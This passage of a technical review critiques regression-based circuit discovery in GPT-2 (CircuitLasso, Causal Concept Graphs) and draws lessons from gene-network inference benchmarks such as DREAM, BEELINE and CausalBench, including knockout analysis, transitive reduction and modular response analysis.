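CircuitLasso was about three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate. The two had the same distance in 11 of the 16 synthetic cases and differed by at most 1 in the other five. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had the lowest mean distance, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Yin and colleagues say CircuitLasso achieves comparable accuracy with less computation, but they don't claim a statistically significant difference.

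The distances are small partly because the circuits are small. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 edges in total, so an empty graph would have a mean distance of 3.31, compared with 2.35 for CircuitLasso. Missed edges account for 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. It found no true edges in four cases, and in one circuit with eight edges it made 11 errors, three more than an empty graph would. The averages also imply a distance on IOI of about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG, but about 12 for EAP. CircuitLasso's speed is therefore a clearer advantage than its accuracy.

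CircuitLasso's prompts may also have helped. Yin and colleagues gave it the same normal and corrupted prompts that the other methods use, combined into one data set. The model ran undisturbed on all of them, so the data are still observational, but the corrupted prompts introduce task-relevant variation that an ordinary text sample might lack.

### CircuitLasso on SAE features

Speed matters most for SAE features because the number of possible edges is enormous. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. They averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of a sentence and used the features of each layer to predict those of the next. Each layer had 32,768 features, so the possible predictors outnumbered the sentences almost four to one, much as genes outnumber samples.

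Some of the resulting paths connect features with the same label. One connects features for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12, which could be the same signal passing through the residual stream. Another edge connects a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest the two concepts often occur in the same sentence.

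One of their example sentences is "He said that himself was hungry". The "-self" feature is active only on "himself". If the hunger feature is active on "hungry", as its label suggests, it can't affect the "-self" feature in this sentence, because "hungry" comes later and attention in GPT-2 can't carry information to earlier tokens. The two features are active on different tokens, but averaging over the sentence makes them co-active. Fitting the regression token by token would avoid this error, but it would miss effects that attention carries between tokens unless the regression also included earlier positions.

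Yin and colleagues also interpret an edge from the hunger feature to a feature for eating as capturing cause and effect, since hunger leads people to eat. They describe an edge from eating to hunger as apparently anti-causal. But the order of events in the world doesn't determine how features affect each other in a model. The eating feature could help activate the hunger feature, or the two might not affect each other at all.

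To test the graph's nodes, they ablated features in GPT-2 and got results comparable to those of SHIFT, an intervention-based method. To test the edges, they set individual weights to 0, but only in the fitted linear model, so the result shows which weights the regression relies on, not which connections GPT-2 uses. The final regression, which predicts from layer 12 whether a sentence is grammatical, was right for 72.8% of test sentences, and for 69.1% with a penalty that shrank the weights to almost nothing.

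They also removed gender-related features from classifiers that predict people's professions from their biographies. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, their method took 36.5 seconds and reached 90.5% accuracy, while SHIFT took 257.6 seconds and reached 88.5%. The features all came from one layer, so this too shows that regression can find useful nodes.

Yin and colleagues do not claim identifiability, which would mean that the data determine the true graph uniquely under certain assumptions. The assumptions needed are that no common source is missing, the unexplained part of each component behaves like suitable random noise, and the formula has the right form. They acknowledge that all three hold at best approximately in a transformer. Their benchmark results are evidence that the method can find some true edges in small known circuits, but the "-self" edge shows that it can also produce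 false ones among SAE features.

### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) use a similar regression without a known order. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks and trained an SAE with 256 features on the residual stream at layer 12, averaged over tokens. For each benchmark, they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a sparse linear model that predicts each feature from the others. A penalty on cycles forces the edges to have a consistent direction. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 edges.

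The SAE computes all the features in parallel from a single vector at one layer, so none can affect another within a forward pass. An edge may still describe a useful statistical dependency, but its direction comes from the fitting procedure and can't represent a signal passing from one feature to the other.

Meherab and colleagues evaluated the graphs with their Causal Fidelity Score. They set a feature to 0 and measured the average change in the features its outgoing edges point to. The score is the average ratio of this change for features with many outgoing edges to that for randomly chosen features. Causal Concept Graphs scored 5.65, compared with 3.38 for choosing features by variance, 2.48 by strength of activity, and 1.03 at random.

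But the features are set to 0 only in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2. Setting a feature to 0 changes each neighbour by the feature's activity times the edge weight, so the score is calculated from the same weights that define the graph. A false edge with a large weight raises the score as much as an equally weighted true edge would.

The random comparison is also weak. Many randomly chosen features have no outgoing edges, so their effect is 0 and the ratio hits its upper limit of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing only random features with outgoing edges. They call the current score a lower bound because of the limit, but their suggested change would increase the effects in the denominator and could reduce the score. Testing whether the edges exist in GPT-2 would require running the model with a feature altered at layer 12 and measuring the response in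 a later layer, so the graph would need features from more than one layer.

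## What the DREAM benchmarks found about gene network inference

Yin et al. and Meherab et al. each scored a method of their own. Biologists were in the same position in the mid-2000s. New methods for inferring gene networks were appearing at a rate that doubled every two years. Marbach, Prill et al. note that researchers usually compared only a few methods, including some of their own. The DREAM project (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) began in 2006 to provide an impartial test.

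### How a DREAM challenge works

Gustavo Stolovitzky of IBM and Andrea Califano of Columbia University presented the plan for DREAM at a workshop in New York in September 2006. According to the workshop abstracts published by DIMACS (2006), a mathematics and computer science centre that co-sponsored it, the organisers would release data from networks whose wiring they knew but did not disclose, and teams would try to infer it. The plan was modelled on CASP, a competition in which teams predict the shape of a protein that a laboratory has determined but not yet published. Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010) argue in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* that algorithm designers need such outside tests because their own can give them "a false sense of security".

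Each team receives expression data without the genes' names and returns a list of possible edges, ranked by confidence. The organisers compare the list with the hidden gold standard and calculate the probability p that a random list would do at least as well. In the third challenge, DREAM3, a team's score was −log₁₀ p, so a p of 10⁻³⁰ gave a score of 30.

One of the DREAM3 networks had 10 genes and therefore 90 possible edges. The winning team's first four edges were all correct, as were seven of its first ten, for a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A very small p-value does not guarantee that most of the predicted edges are correct. On the 100-gene networks, the top four teams all scored above 30, but most methods had a precision below 50%. Marbach, Prill and colleagues found that 11 of the 29 methods were, on average, not significantly better than random guessing.

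### Realism or known truth

The DREAM3 networks were simulated because participants might recognise a well-studied real network, and no experiment could establish the complete wiring of an unfamiliar one. Simulation solves both problems, but the data may not resemble those from a cell. At the founding workshop, Pedro Mendes presented two simulated networks and argued that more realistic networks provide less well-defined measures of success. Another group at DIMACS described a compromise. They had built a network of only five genes inside yeast cells, after deleting the cells' own copies of those genes, which gave them real measurements and known wiring.

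After the second challenge, some participants objected to scoring inferred networks. They argued that a biological network is a model, so teams should predict only what an experimenter can measure. Prill and colleagues saw merit in this, and DREAM3 included such tasks. In one, teams ranked 50 genes by their expression in a mutant yeast strain at eight points in time. Prill and colleagues also kept network inference because biologists continued to publish and fund it. Most teams did little better than chance across the four DREAM3 tasks, including those where the right answer was a measurement.

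### The fifth challenge

DREAM5 combined simulated and real data. The table shows the four datasets as Marbach, Costello and colleagues describe them.

| Dataset | Candidate regulators | Genes | Microarrays | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 195 | 1,643 | 805 | the complete network, 3,940 edges |
| *E. coli* | 296 | 4,297 | 805 | 2,066 edges with strong experimental evidence |
| Yeast | 183 | 5,667 | 536 | edges with evidence of binding and an evolutionarily conserved binding site |
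| *S. aureus* | 90 | 2,677 | 160 | none large enough for scoring |

The simulated network was a copy of the known *E. coli* gene network with 10% random edges added. The organisers compared 35 methods, 29 from participating teams and six existing ones that they ran themselves. Eight used regression, five mutual information and three correlation. Six used Bayesian networks, which search for a graph of conditional dependencies that fits the data. Five combined several approaches, and the remaining eight included GENIE3's random forest and a neural network.

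Haury and colleagues entered TIGRESS, which came third overall even though they report setting its parameters arbitrarily. They had four sets of expression data and a list of transcription factors, but no correct answers to tune the parameters against. They chose the number of repetitions so that the program would finish within two days. They learned only after the deadline that one network was simulated and which organisms the others came from.

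The organisers accepted up to 100,000 edges per network and ignored predictions about genes that the gold standard did not cover. They used both the ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), because the ROC AUC can be misleadingly high when true edges are rare. In the simulated network, only 1.2% of about 320,000 possible edges are true. If a method ranked all the true edges in the top tenth of its list, but ordered that tenth randomly, its ROC AUC would be about 0.96. Only about 12% of the edges in that tenth would be true, so its AUPR would be about 0.12.

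To calculate p-values, the organisers generated 25,000 random lists by drawing edges from the teams' submissions and shuffling their ranks. The overall score averaged the logarithms of the p-values across the three networks with gold standards.

### Different winners on different networks

GENIE3 had the best overall score, followed by a method based on analysis of variance. But these two were the best only on *E. coli*. Two regression methods had the highest AUPR on the simulated network, and two combined methods had the highest on yeast. Several teams did significantly better than ARACNE and CLR, two established methods based on mutual information.

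A method's type did not predict its performance well. Regression methods ranged from third place to fourth from the bottom, although several used the same lasso penalty. Marbach, Costello and colleagues attribute much of the difference to resampling of the kind that TIGRESS uses, which all of the best regression methods used and the worst did not.

The DREAM5 paper plots the scores without listing them, but *KBoost*, which presents a newer method, gives figures for six methods on the same data. Of the five shown here, GENIE3 and TIGRESS took part in the challenge, and the other three came later.

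| Method | Simulated: ROC AUC / AUPR | *E. coli*: ROC AUC / AUPR | Yeast: ROC AUC / AUPR | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 41 |
| TIGRESS | 0.75 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.06 | 0.51 / 0.02 | 23 |
| ENNET | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.02 | over 300 |
| GRNBoost2 | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 54 |
| KBoost | 0.88 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.02 | over 300 |

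All five methods did much worse on *E. coli* than on the simulated network, even though the simulation used *E. coli*'s wiring. On yeast they barely beat guessing. With a gold standard as large as *E. coli*'s, a ROC AUC of 0.52 would be about three standard errors above 0.5, so it could be statistically significant but almost useless for choosing which edges to believe.

The overall scores can also mislead. KBoost and ENNET score far higher overall than GENIE3, but they have a lower AUPR on *E. coli* and no advantage on yeast, so their lead must come from the simulated network. The overall score averages the logarithms of p-values, so an extremely small p-value on one network can outweigh mediocre results on the other two. A researcher studying a real bacterium would do better to choose GENIE3 or GRNBoost2.

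### Combining the teams' predictions

Marbach, Costello and colleagues then combined the teams' lists by averaging each edge's rank across them. Compared with the 35 individual methods, this "community network" placed first on the simulated data, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and its overall score was by far the best. Some individual methods beat it on the real data, but the results gave no way to tell in advance which method would suit an organism.

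Combinations of just five randomly chosen methods also performed better, on average, than individual methods, and a combination of 20 ranked first or second in 98% of cases when compared with its own members. Including poor methods did little harm as long as they made up no more than about a fifth of the total. *EnsInfer* later reported that a simple ensemble outperformed every method it combined.

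The gain depends on whether the methods make different mistakes. If each method's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ, then the error of an average of k methods has variance

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ]

If each method's error has variance σ², averaging three methods with unrelated errors reduces the variance to a third of σ². If the errors correlate at 0.8, averaging three methods only reduces it to 87% of σ², and averaging 20 only reduces it to 81%. When the DREAM5 organisers grouped methods by the edges they predicted, the groups largely matched the method families, even though accuracy within a family varied widely. As the calculation suggests, combining three methods from different groups worked better than combining three from the same group.

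A combined network can also show which regulators have many targets, even if many of its individual edges are wrong. *ComHub* counted each regulator's predicted targets in the combined DREAM5 networks and compared the counts with the gold standards. The correlation was 0.71 for the simulated network and 0.38 for *E. coli*. Combining six methods was enough to reach at least 85% of the maximum correlation on both networks, so adding more did not close this gap.

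### Testing new edges in the laboratory

The organisers also used the community network to predict unknown edges in *E. coli*. They kept its top 1,688 edges and estimated from the gold standard that 50% were true. They then chose five transcription factors and tested all 53 new targets that the network predicted for them.

For each factor, they used a chemical known to activate it, such as copper sulphate for the copper regulator. They measured how much the chemical changed a target's expression in normal cells and in cells without the factor, then divided the first change by the second. They counted an edge as supported if the ratio was above 1.8. Of the 53 edges, 23 (43%) met this threshold, and 20 of those had a ratio above 2.

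That is close to the expected 50%, but a single factor, purR, accounted for 10 of the 23. The rate for the other four factors combined was 13 out of 41, or 32%. Overall precision can therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of a particular regulator's edges.

Marbach, Costello and colleagues interpret the results as support for direct regulation, and add that showing physical binding would take another experiment. The comparison with cells lacking the factor rules out the possibility that the chemical affects the target without going through the factor, but the factor could still act on the target through another gene. In the terms used for transformers, the test establishes that the factor has a total effect on the target, but not whether that effect is direct.

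### Why yeast was so hard

The DREAM5 organisers discuss two main reasons for the failure on yeast. First, yeast's gold standard was less complete than that of *E. coli*, which has the best-known regulatory network of any free-living organism. Second, the mRNA levels of yeast's transcription factors correlate weakly with those of their targets, which the organisers attribute to regulation after the cell has made the mRNA.

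Missing edges alone are unlikely to explain the scores. Suppose the gold standard omits true edges at random, and these make up a share m of the pairs that it treats as unconnected. If A is the ROC AUC that a method would get with a complete list, its measured ROC AUC is

(1 − m)A + 0.5m

With m at 2%, a true value of 0.82 would fall only to 0.81. Edges missing from the gold standard lower precision more, because every correct prediction of one counts as an error.

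False entries in the gold standard could lower the ROC AUC much more. If a share w of the listed edges are not real regulation, and a method ranks them no higher than random pairs, the same formula applies with w in place of m. Mateusiak and colleagues found that typically only about 20% of the genes bound by a yeast factor responded when cells made more of it. If 80% of the listed edges were false, a method as good as GENIE3 was on *E. coli* would score 0.52 instead of 0.62, and 0.52 is what GENIE3 actually scored on yeast. The DREAM5 list probably had a smaller share of false edges, because it also required a conserved binding site. Still, the calculation shows that a list based on binding could make a useful method score close to chance.

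Weak correlation has more direct support than the other reason the organisers give, because they measured it. But the measurement depends on which genes count as a factor's targets. If the factor binds many of the listed targets without regulating them, their expression would correlate poorly with its own even if the factor's mRNA level perfectly tracked its activity. DREAM5 therefore doesn't establish how much of the failure was due to regulation after transcription.

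Differences in the data may also have contributed. Methods that used experiments that deleted or overexpressed a factor were better at finding that factor's targets. The *E. coli* data included 67 microarrays from such experiments, but the yeast data included only three.

These problems could mean that the gold standards were too poor to judge the methods at all. This is a serious concern for yeast, where the near-chance scores are weak evidence that the inferred edges were wrong. It is less serious for the other results. The organisers of DREAM3 knew every edge in its simulated networks, and more than a third of the methods still failed to beat chance. In *E. coli*, laboratory tests checked new edges without relying on the gold standard, and they gave a precision similar to the one estimated from it.

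### Benchmarks with single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing seemed likely to help because it provides hundreds or thousands of samples from one experiment and shows how cells differ. *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data* (Pratapa, Jalihal and Law, 2020) introduced BEELINE, a benchmark that tests this by running 12 inference algorithms in a common framework.

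Several earlier studies had created single-cell data with GeneNetWeaver, the simulator used for DREAM5. Pratapa and colleagues tried it on six small networks that should have produced cells developing along distinct paths, but they could see no such paths in the data. So they wrote a new simulator, BoolODE, in which a logical rule determines how each gene's regulators combine. A method's score on simulated data thus depends on the simulator as well as the network.

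BEELINE also includes seven real datasets from human and mouse cells. According to *KEGNI*, these range from 383 to 1,071 cells, and each comes with three kinds of reference network: binding in the same or similar cell types, binding in any cell type, and functional interactions between genes. The algorithms were only moderately accurate, and they recovered the simple synthetic networks better than networks based on published models of real developmental processes. Methods that did not require the cells to be ordered by developmental time were generally more accurate than those that did.

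Technical noise is part of the reason. *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods* describes a test of 15 methods on 139 simulated datasets that varied in number of genes and share of missing values. The inferred networks were inconsistent across datasets, which suggests the methods were sensitive to noise. Measuring more cells also can't reveal protein activity that mRNA levels don't reflect.

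*Incorporation of prior knowledge to improve gene regulatory network inference* (Stock, 2025) still describes performance on single-cell data as "at best, moderate". More complex methods did not consistently beat correlation. Stock also tested whether algorithms recovered a network's overall structure and found them generally insensitive to structural features such as those associated with stability.

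*geneRNIB* (Nourisa, Passemiers and colleagues, 2025) uses five datasets to evaluate networks in the cell type and condition they came from. Regulation differs between these contexts. An edge found in liver cells may be absent in blood, so a reference network from one can unfairly penalise a correct prediction about the other. There is still no universally accepted ground truth, so the organisers expect to keep revising their measures. Whenever they add a dataset or a measure, geneRNIB rescores the earlier networks and updates a public leaderboard. Rescoring keeps the results up to date, but the leaderboard also lets developers adjust their methods after seeing their scores, which the DREAM5 teams could not do before the deadline.

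Single-cell data have thus changed the scale of network inference more than its accuracy. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* likewise reports that results on synthetic data do not reflect performance on real systems.

### Predictions for co-activation methods in language models

The gene benchmarks suggest four hypotheses that interpretability researchers could test:

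- A method's rank on artificial networks is a poor guide to its rank on trained ones. To check this, researchers could score the same methods on transformers with built-in circuits and on GPT-2 small, using interventions to establish the edges in the latter, and see whether the rankings agree.

- The best method varies with the task and the model. If so, success on IOI would be a weak reason to use a method on an unfamiliar behaviour. A method that came first across many unrelated tasks would count against this hypothesis.

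- Averaging several methods helps only if their errors differ. Correlation, PMI and canonical correlation all respond to common input, so an average of the three should keep most of the false edges it causes. Adding a method that uses the model's weights should remove more of them than adding a fourth measure of co-activation.

- Scores fall when developers cannot see the answers. O'Neill and Bui's method, for example, scored higher when they tuned it to reproduce the accepted circuits. The IOI circuit cannot serve as a blind test, because it has been public since 2022. But researchers could build new models with known circuits and keep the wiring secret until every team has submitted its edges.

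## How gene perturbation experiments separate direct from indirect effects

Biologists test edges that observational data cannot settle by disturbing one gene at a time and measuring how the others respond. This rules out common input, because disabling one of two genes that share a regulator leaves the other unchanged. It also shows the direction of an effect, but it does not by itself show whether the effect is direct.

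### What a table of knockouts contains

Suppose the chain from a through b to c consists of genes, and a researcher lowers each of them by one unit in turn.

| Gene lowered | Fall in a | Fall in b | Fall in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry is a total effect, so drawing an edge for every response would add a false one from a to c.

*Assessment of Network Inference Methods* describes the problem in terms of graphs. Knocking out every gene once, without noise, would give the network's transitive closure, which has an edge from one gene to another whenever a path leads from the first to the second. Many networks share the same closure. For instance, adding a direct edge from a to c does not change the closure of the chain. The paper rescored the fourth DREAM challenge (DREAM4) without the edges whose presence knockouts could not determine,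 and the teams' ranking changed markedly.

### Why knockouts won DREAM3

Knockouts were still the most useful data in DREAM3. *Improved Reconstruction of In Silico Gene Regulatory Networks* (Yip, Alexander and colleagues, 2010) describes the method that came first on all three network sizes. The method estimated each gene's noise from the knockouts that seemed not to affect it. It then ranked pairs highest if the response had less than a 1% chance of being noise. The table shows the totals for these top-ranked predictions across the five networks of each size.

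| Network size | Edges predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 genes | 63 | 45 | 71% | 54% |
| 50 genes | 751 | 361 | 48% | 65% |
| 100 genes | 2,636 | 886 | 34% | 66% |

For the 100-gene networks, Yip and colleagues took their next 9,028 predictions from differential equations they had fitted to time series. Only 159 were correct.

Precision fell as the networks grew, and noise explains only part of this. The 100-gene networks have about 48,000 unconnected pairs, so a 1% error rate would produce about 480 false edges, but the method predicted 1,750. Indirect effects probably account for most of the rest. In one 10-gene network, nine of the first ten predictions were correct. The tenth was that gene 1 activates gene 9 directly. The effect is actually indirect, because gene 1 represses gene 4, which represses gene 9, so removing gene 1 lowers gene 9.

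The noise model did not need to be elaborate. Prill and colleagues tried a z-score, which measures how unusual B's expression is when A is missing:

z(A→B) = (B without A − mean of B) / (standard deviation of B)

The score uses the mean and standard deviation across all strains. Ranking edges by its size would have placed second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. This method suited the kind of noise in these simulations, so Prill and colleagues don't recommend it for general use. But its success suggests that the winners did well more because of the knockout data than because of their modelling.

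### Transitive reduction

One way to remove shortcuts is to keep only the edges needed to explain the responses. If a affects b and b affects c, the path through b could explain why c responds to a, so the edge from a to c is unnecessary. Transitive reduction removes such edges until the graph is as small as possible without losing any observed influence. In 2001, Andreas Wagner proposed reconstructing gene networks this way.

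Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente (2010), in *From Knockouts to Networks*, used a version of it in DREAM4:

1. Compute a z-score for every gene in every knockout, and rank the possible edges by its size.
2. Draw an edge wherever the score exceeds a threshold.
3. Merge genes that influence each other in a loop into a single node, so that the graph has no cycles.
4. If a longer path connects the same two nodes as an edge, move that edge below all the necessary ones in the ranking.

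They came first among 19 teams on the 100-gene networks. Most of their success came from the z-scores, which alone gave a mean AUPR of 0.360. Moving the unnecessary edges down the ranking raised it to 0.373, with gains on three networks and losses on two. A different threshold would have given 0.426, but they found this only after the organisers had released the answers.

Another part of DREAM4 shows how much harder the task was without knockouts. Teams received data in which small random changes affected all genes at once. GENIE3 won with a mean AUPR of 0.189, and plain correlation tied for second place, according to the scores in *Gene Regulatory Network Inference from Multifactorial Perturbation Data* (Xiong and Zhou, 2012). These were different 100-gene networks, so the comparison with Pinna and colleagues is only approximate.

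Transitive reduction wrongly removes a direct edge whenever an indirect path connects the same two nodes. If a affects c both directly and through b, the path through b makes the direct edge look unnecessary. Pinna and colleagues accept this error because simple chains are much more common in gene networks than feed-forward loops. That assumption is less safe in a transformer, where the residual stream can turn any chain into a feed-forward loop. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* also warns that transitive reduction does not, in general, guarantee an accurate graph.

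Loops are another problem. Pinna and colleagues leave the edges inside a loop alone because which ones are unnecessary depends on the order of removal. This can affect much of a real network. *Inferring Regulatory Networks by Combining Perturbation Screens and Steady State Gene Expression* analysed knockouts and knockdowns of 269 yeast transcription factors and found 113 that could all reach one another through the graph, so this kind of transitive reduction would not remove any edges among them. A single false edge can also create such a group by connecting the end of a chain back to its start.

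Later versions remove a direct edge only if an indirect path convincingly explains the effect. *Reconstruction of large-scale regulatory networks based on perturbation graphs and transitive reduction* describes TRANSWESD, a method that uses the signs and strengths of the edges. A path of two activating edges can't explain why one gene represses another, so TRANSWESD keeps the direct edge. *fastBMA* similarly removes a direct edge only if an indirect path explains the response better.

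### Modular response analysis

The strength of a response contains more information than these rules use. In the chain, the path through b accounts for exactly the observed response of 0.4. If the response were 0.6, the path would leave 0.2 unexplained. Boris Kholodenko and colleagues published a general version of this calculation in 2002 as part of modular response analysis.

Let T be the table of responses above, with a row for each perturbed gene, and let V be its inverse. The direct effect of gene i on gene j is

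D(i,j) = −V(i,j) / V(j,j)

For the chain,

T = [1, 0.8, 0.4; 0, 1, 0.5; 0, 0, 1]

V = [1, −0.8, 0; 0, 1, −0.5; 0, 0, 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. The entry of V for a and c is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0. Reversing the signs of the entries off the diagonal gives the correct direct effects: 0.8 from a to b, 0.5 from b to c and 0 from a to c. Network deconvolution uses the same algebra, but modular response analysis applies it to measured responses instead of correlations.

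| | Chain | Chain with a direct effect of 0.2 from a to c |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of a on c | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Does transitive reduction keep the edge? | no | no |
| Direct effect from modular response analysis | 0 | 0.2 |

The researcher doesn't need to know how strong each perturbation was. If the perturbation that lowers b were half as strong, its row would be 0, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing by V(j,j) would still give the same direct effects.

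But the method does need every gene in the network to be perturbed. If the researcher lowers only a, the falls of 0.8 in b and 0.4 in c give a single equation for the two direct effects on c:

D(a,c) + 0.8 · D(b,c) = 0.4

A direct effect of 0.5 from b and none from a would satisfy it, but so would 0.4 from a and none from b.

Responses must also be close to linear, so the changes usually have to be small. Suppose c falls by half the square of the fall in b. Lowering b by 1 then lowers c by 0.5. Lowering a by 1 lowers b by 0.8, which lowers c by only 0.32. The calculated direct effect of a on c is 0.32 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.08, which wrongly implies that a represses c. A complete knockout is a large change, so it is likely to cause this kind of error.

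Small changes are harder to distinguish from noise, and the calculation amplifies that noise. If the chain's three responses have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the direct effect from a to c has a standard deviation of about 0.07. In a network of 100 genes, the calculation combines thousands of measurements, so errors can accumulate across the table.

### Perturb-seq and CausalBench

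In 2010, Pinna and colleagues thought real experiments were unlikely ever to provide knockout data as complete as DREAM4's. Perturb-seq has since brought biologists much closer to that completeness. It combines CRISPR, a technique for targeting chosen genes, with single-cell RNA sequencing. Researchers give many cells a mixture of guide molecules, each aimed at one gene. They measure each cell's mRNA and identify the guide it received, so a single experiment can test thousands of perturbations.

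*A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) builds the CausalBench benchmark from two such experiments. One used K562 cells, from a human leukaemia, and the other RPE1 cells, from the lining of the retina. In both, the guides reduced gene expression without deleting the genes. Together, the experiments provide over 200,000 measurements of perturbed cells and more than 10,000 of undisturbed ones.

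The true network is unknown, so CausalBench evaluates predictions in two ways. One compares them with databases of known interactions, after removing interactions that the experiments don't support. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The other uses the perturbations themselves. For each predicted edge from A to B, it compares B's expression in undisturbed cells with its expression in cells where A is reduced. The difference is the Wasserstein distance,

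W = ∫ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

where F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of undisturbed and perturbed cells in which B's expression is at most x. A higher average distance means that the predicted edges correspond to larger effects. CausalBench also estimates the false omission rate, the share of omitted edges that do have an effect.

*CausalBench* (2022), an earlier version of the study, found that methods with access to the perturbations did no better than methods without it, although in theory they should. It also found that methods based on causal theory were no better than others. The clearest comparison is between GES, which searches for a network that fits undisturbed cells, and GIES, which extends GES to perturbed cells. The table gives results for K562 from the 2025 version.

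| Method | Uses perturbations? | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | no | 0.160 | 18.5% | 0.013 |
| GIES | yes | 0.155 | 18.2% | 0.023 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.132 | 12.2% | 0.175 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 edges | yes | 0.386 | 14.2% | 0.223 |
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 edges | yes | 0.442 | 13.4% | 0.168 |

The perturbation data barely improved GIES's results. GRNBoost, a faster relative of GENIE3, found many more of the known interactions, but many of its other predictions were wrong.

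Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues suggest several reasons. GIES and some other methods couldn't process all the genes at once, so the researchers divided the genes into subsets and combined the results. A regulator in one subset could then be a hidden common cause for genes in another. Many methods also assume that the network has no feedback loops, that the data include every common cause, or that effects are linear, and none of these assumptions is safe for real cells. Noisy single-cell measurements and differences between cells at different stages of division add to the difficulty.

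The last two methods in the table came from a contest that Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2025) describe in *The CausalBench challenge*. Entrants had to use the perturbations, and the best methods clearly outperformed earlier ones. Mean Difference simply ranks an edge from A to B by how much B's average expression changes when A is reduced. Its mean Wasserstein distance fell from 0.442 to 0.306 when it had only a quarter of the perturbations. It therefore evidently uses information that GIES did not.

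However, Mean Difference ranks edges by their total effects, and the Wasserstein distance is higher for edges with larger ones. In the earlier chain, the false edge from a to c would add an effect of 0.4 to the average, more than a true edge with an effect of 0.2. High scores on this measure are therefore weak evidence that a method can separate direct from indirect effects. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues note that some edges Mean Difference predicted for the gene RUVBL1 were probably indirect.

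### Newer tests and methods

Simulated networks make it possible to test for indirect edges. Sprengel and Velten (2026) compared six methods on simulated and real data in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. On noise-free simulations with 10 genes, the best methods based on causal theory scored 0.90 and 0.92 on a scale that combines precision and recall but favours precision. Mean Difference scored 0.80, and GRNBoost2, which ignores which gene was perturbed, scored 0.53, so perturbations helped under these favourable conditions. As expected, Mean Difference mistook some indirect effects for direct edges.

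The advantage of the causal methods disappeared on harder data. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best, with an AUPR of 0.62. Sprengel and Velten then used data from melanoma cells in which researchers had targeted 248 genes. After quality control, 221 remained, with 3 to 435 cells each. When the methods were run on all 221 genes, no two shared more than 4.8% of their combined edges. Mean Difference again tended to score highest, but the measures used can't reliably distinguish direct from indirect effects. Sprengel and Velten advise biologists to interpret the networks with caution.

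A different approach is to make the inversion in modular response analysis less sensitive to noise. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) presents inverse sparse regression (inspre), which looks for a matrix with few nonzero entries whose inverse is close to the noisy table of responses, rather than inverting the table exactly. Brown and colleagues applied it to 788 genes from a Perturb-seq experiment in K562 cells. The resulting network had a few genes with very many connections and short paths between most genes. Many networks have these properties, so finding them here doesn't confirm individual edges.

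Researchers have also tried to predict the effects of perturbations that an experiment left out. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding a model's predictions to real data significantly lowered the false omission rate of the best CausalBench methods. But Alwani and Wang tested four other models in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* and concluded that the models' predictions undermined network recovery. If a model exaggerates effects, weak or indirect responses may look like strong edges. Researchers therefore need to check predicted effects against real ones before using them to infer a network.

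### Designing the experiment

A single knockout can miss a real edge if another gene has the same effect. In one of the DREAM3 networks, three genes repressed a fourth, and two of them were highly active. Removing the third repressor barely changed the target, so Yip and colleagues' knockout analysis missed the edge. Knocking out several repressors together could reveal it, but a network of 100 genes has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to test. Yip and colleagues recovered the edge from a time series in which the third repressor's level fell while the other two stayed high. Researchers could reserve combined knockouts for genes they already suspect are interchangeable.

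The best size of perturbation depends on the analysis. Pinna and colleagues consistently got better results from complete knockouts than from halving a gene's expression rate, because the responses were stronger. Most of the methods that Sprengel and Velten tested also did better with larger reductions in expression. Modular response analysis, by contrast, needs changes small enough for responses to be roughly linear. Reducing a gene's expression by several amounts would show whether the responses are proportional to the reduction.

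Measuring soon after the perturbation is a more direct way to separate the two kinds of effect. After a change in a, b's protein level must change before c can respond through b. A measurement taken before then should mostly show direct effects, provided the experimenter can remove a's protein quickly. But a measurement taken too early may show very little, because existing mRNA takes time to decay. If a target's mRNA has a half-life of 30 minutes and production stops completely, its level falls by only about 21% in the first 10 minutes. In knockout strains, by contrast, indirect effects have had many generations to spread.

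Off-target effects can create false edges in any of these designs. If a guide meant for gene a also reduces c, the result looks like an effect of a on c. Researchers can check for this by aiming several guides with different sequences at the same gene. An effect that appears with only one guide may be off-target. Guides that match no gene serve as a further control by showing how cells respond to the procedure itself.

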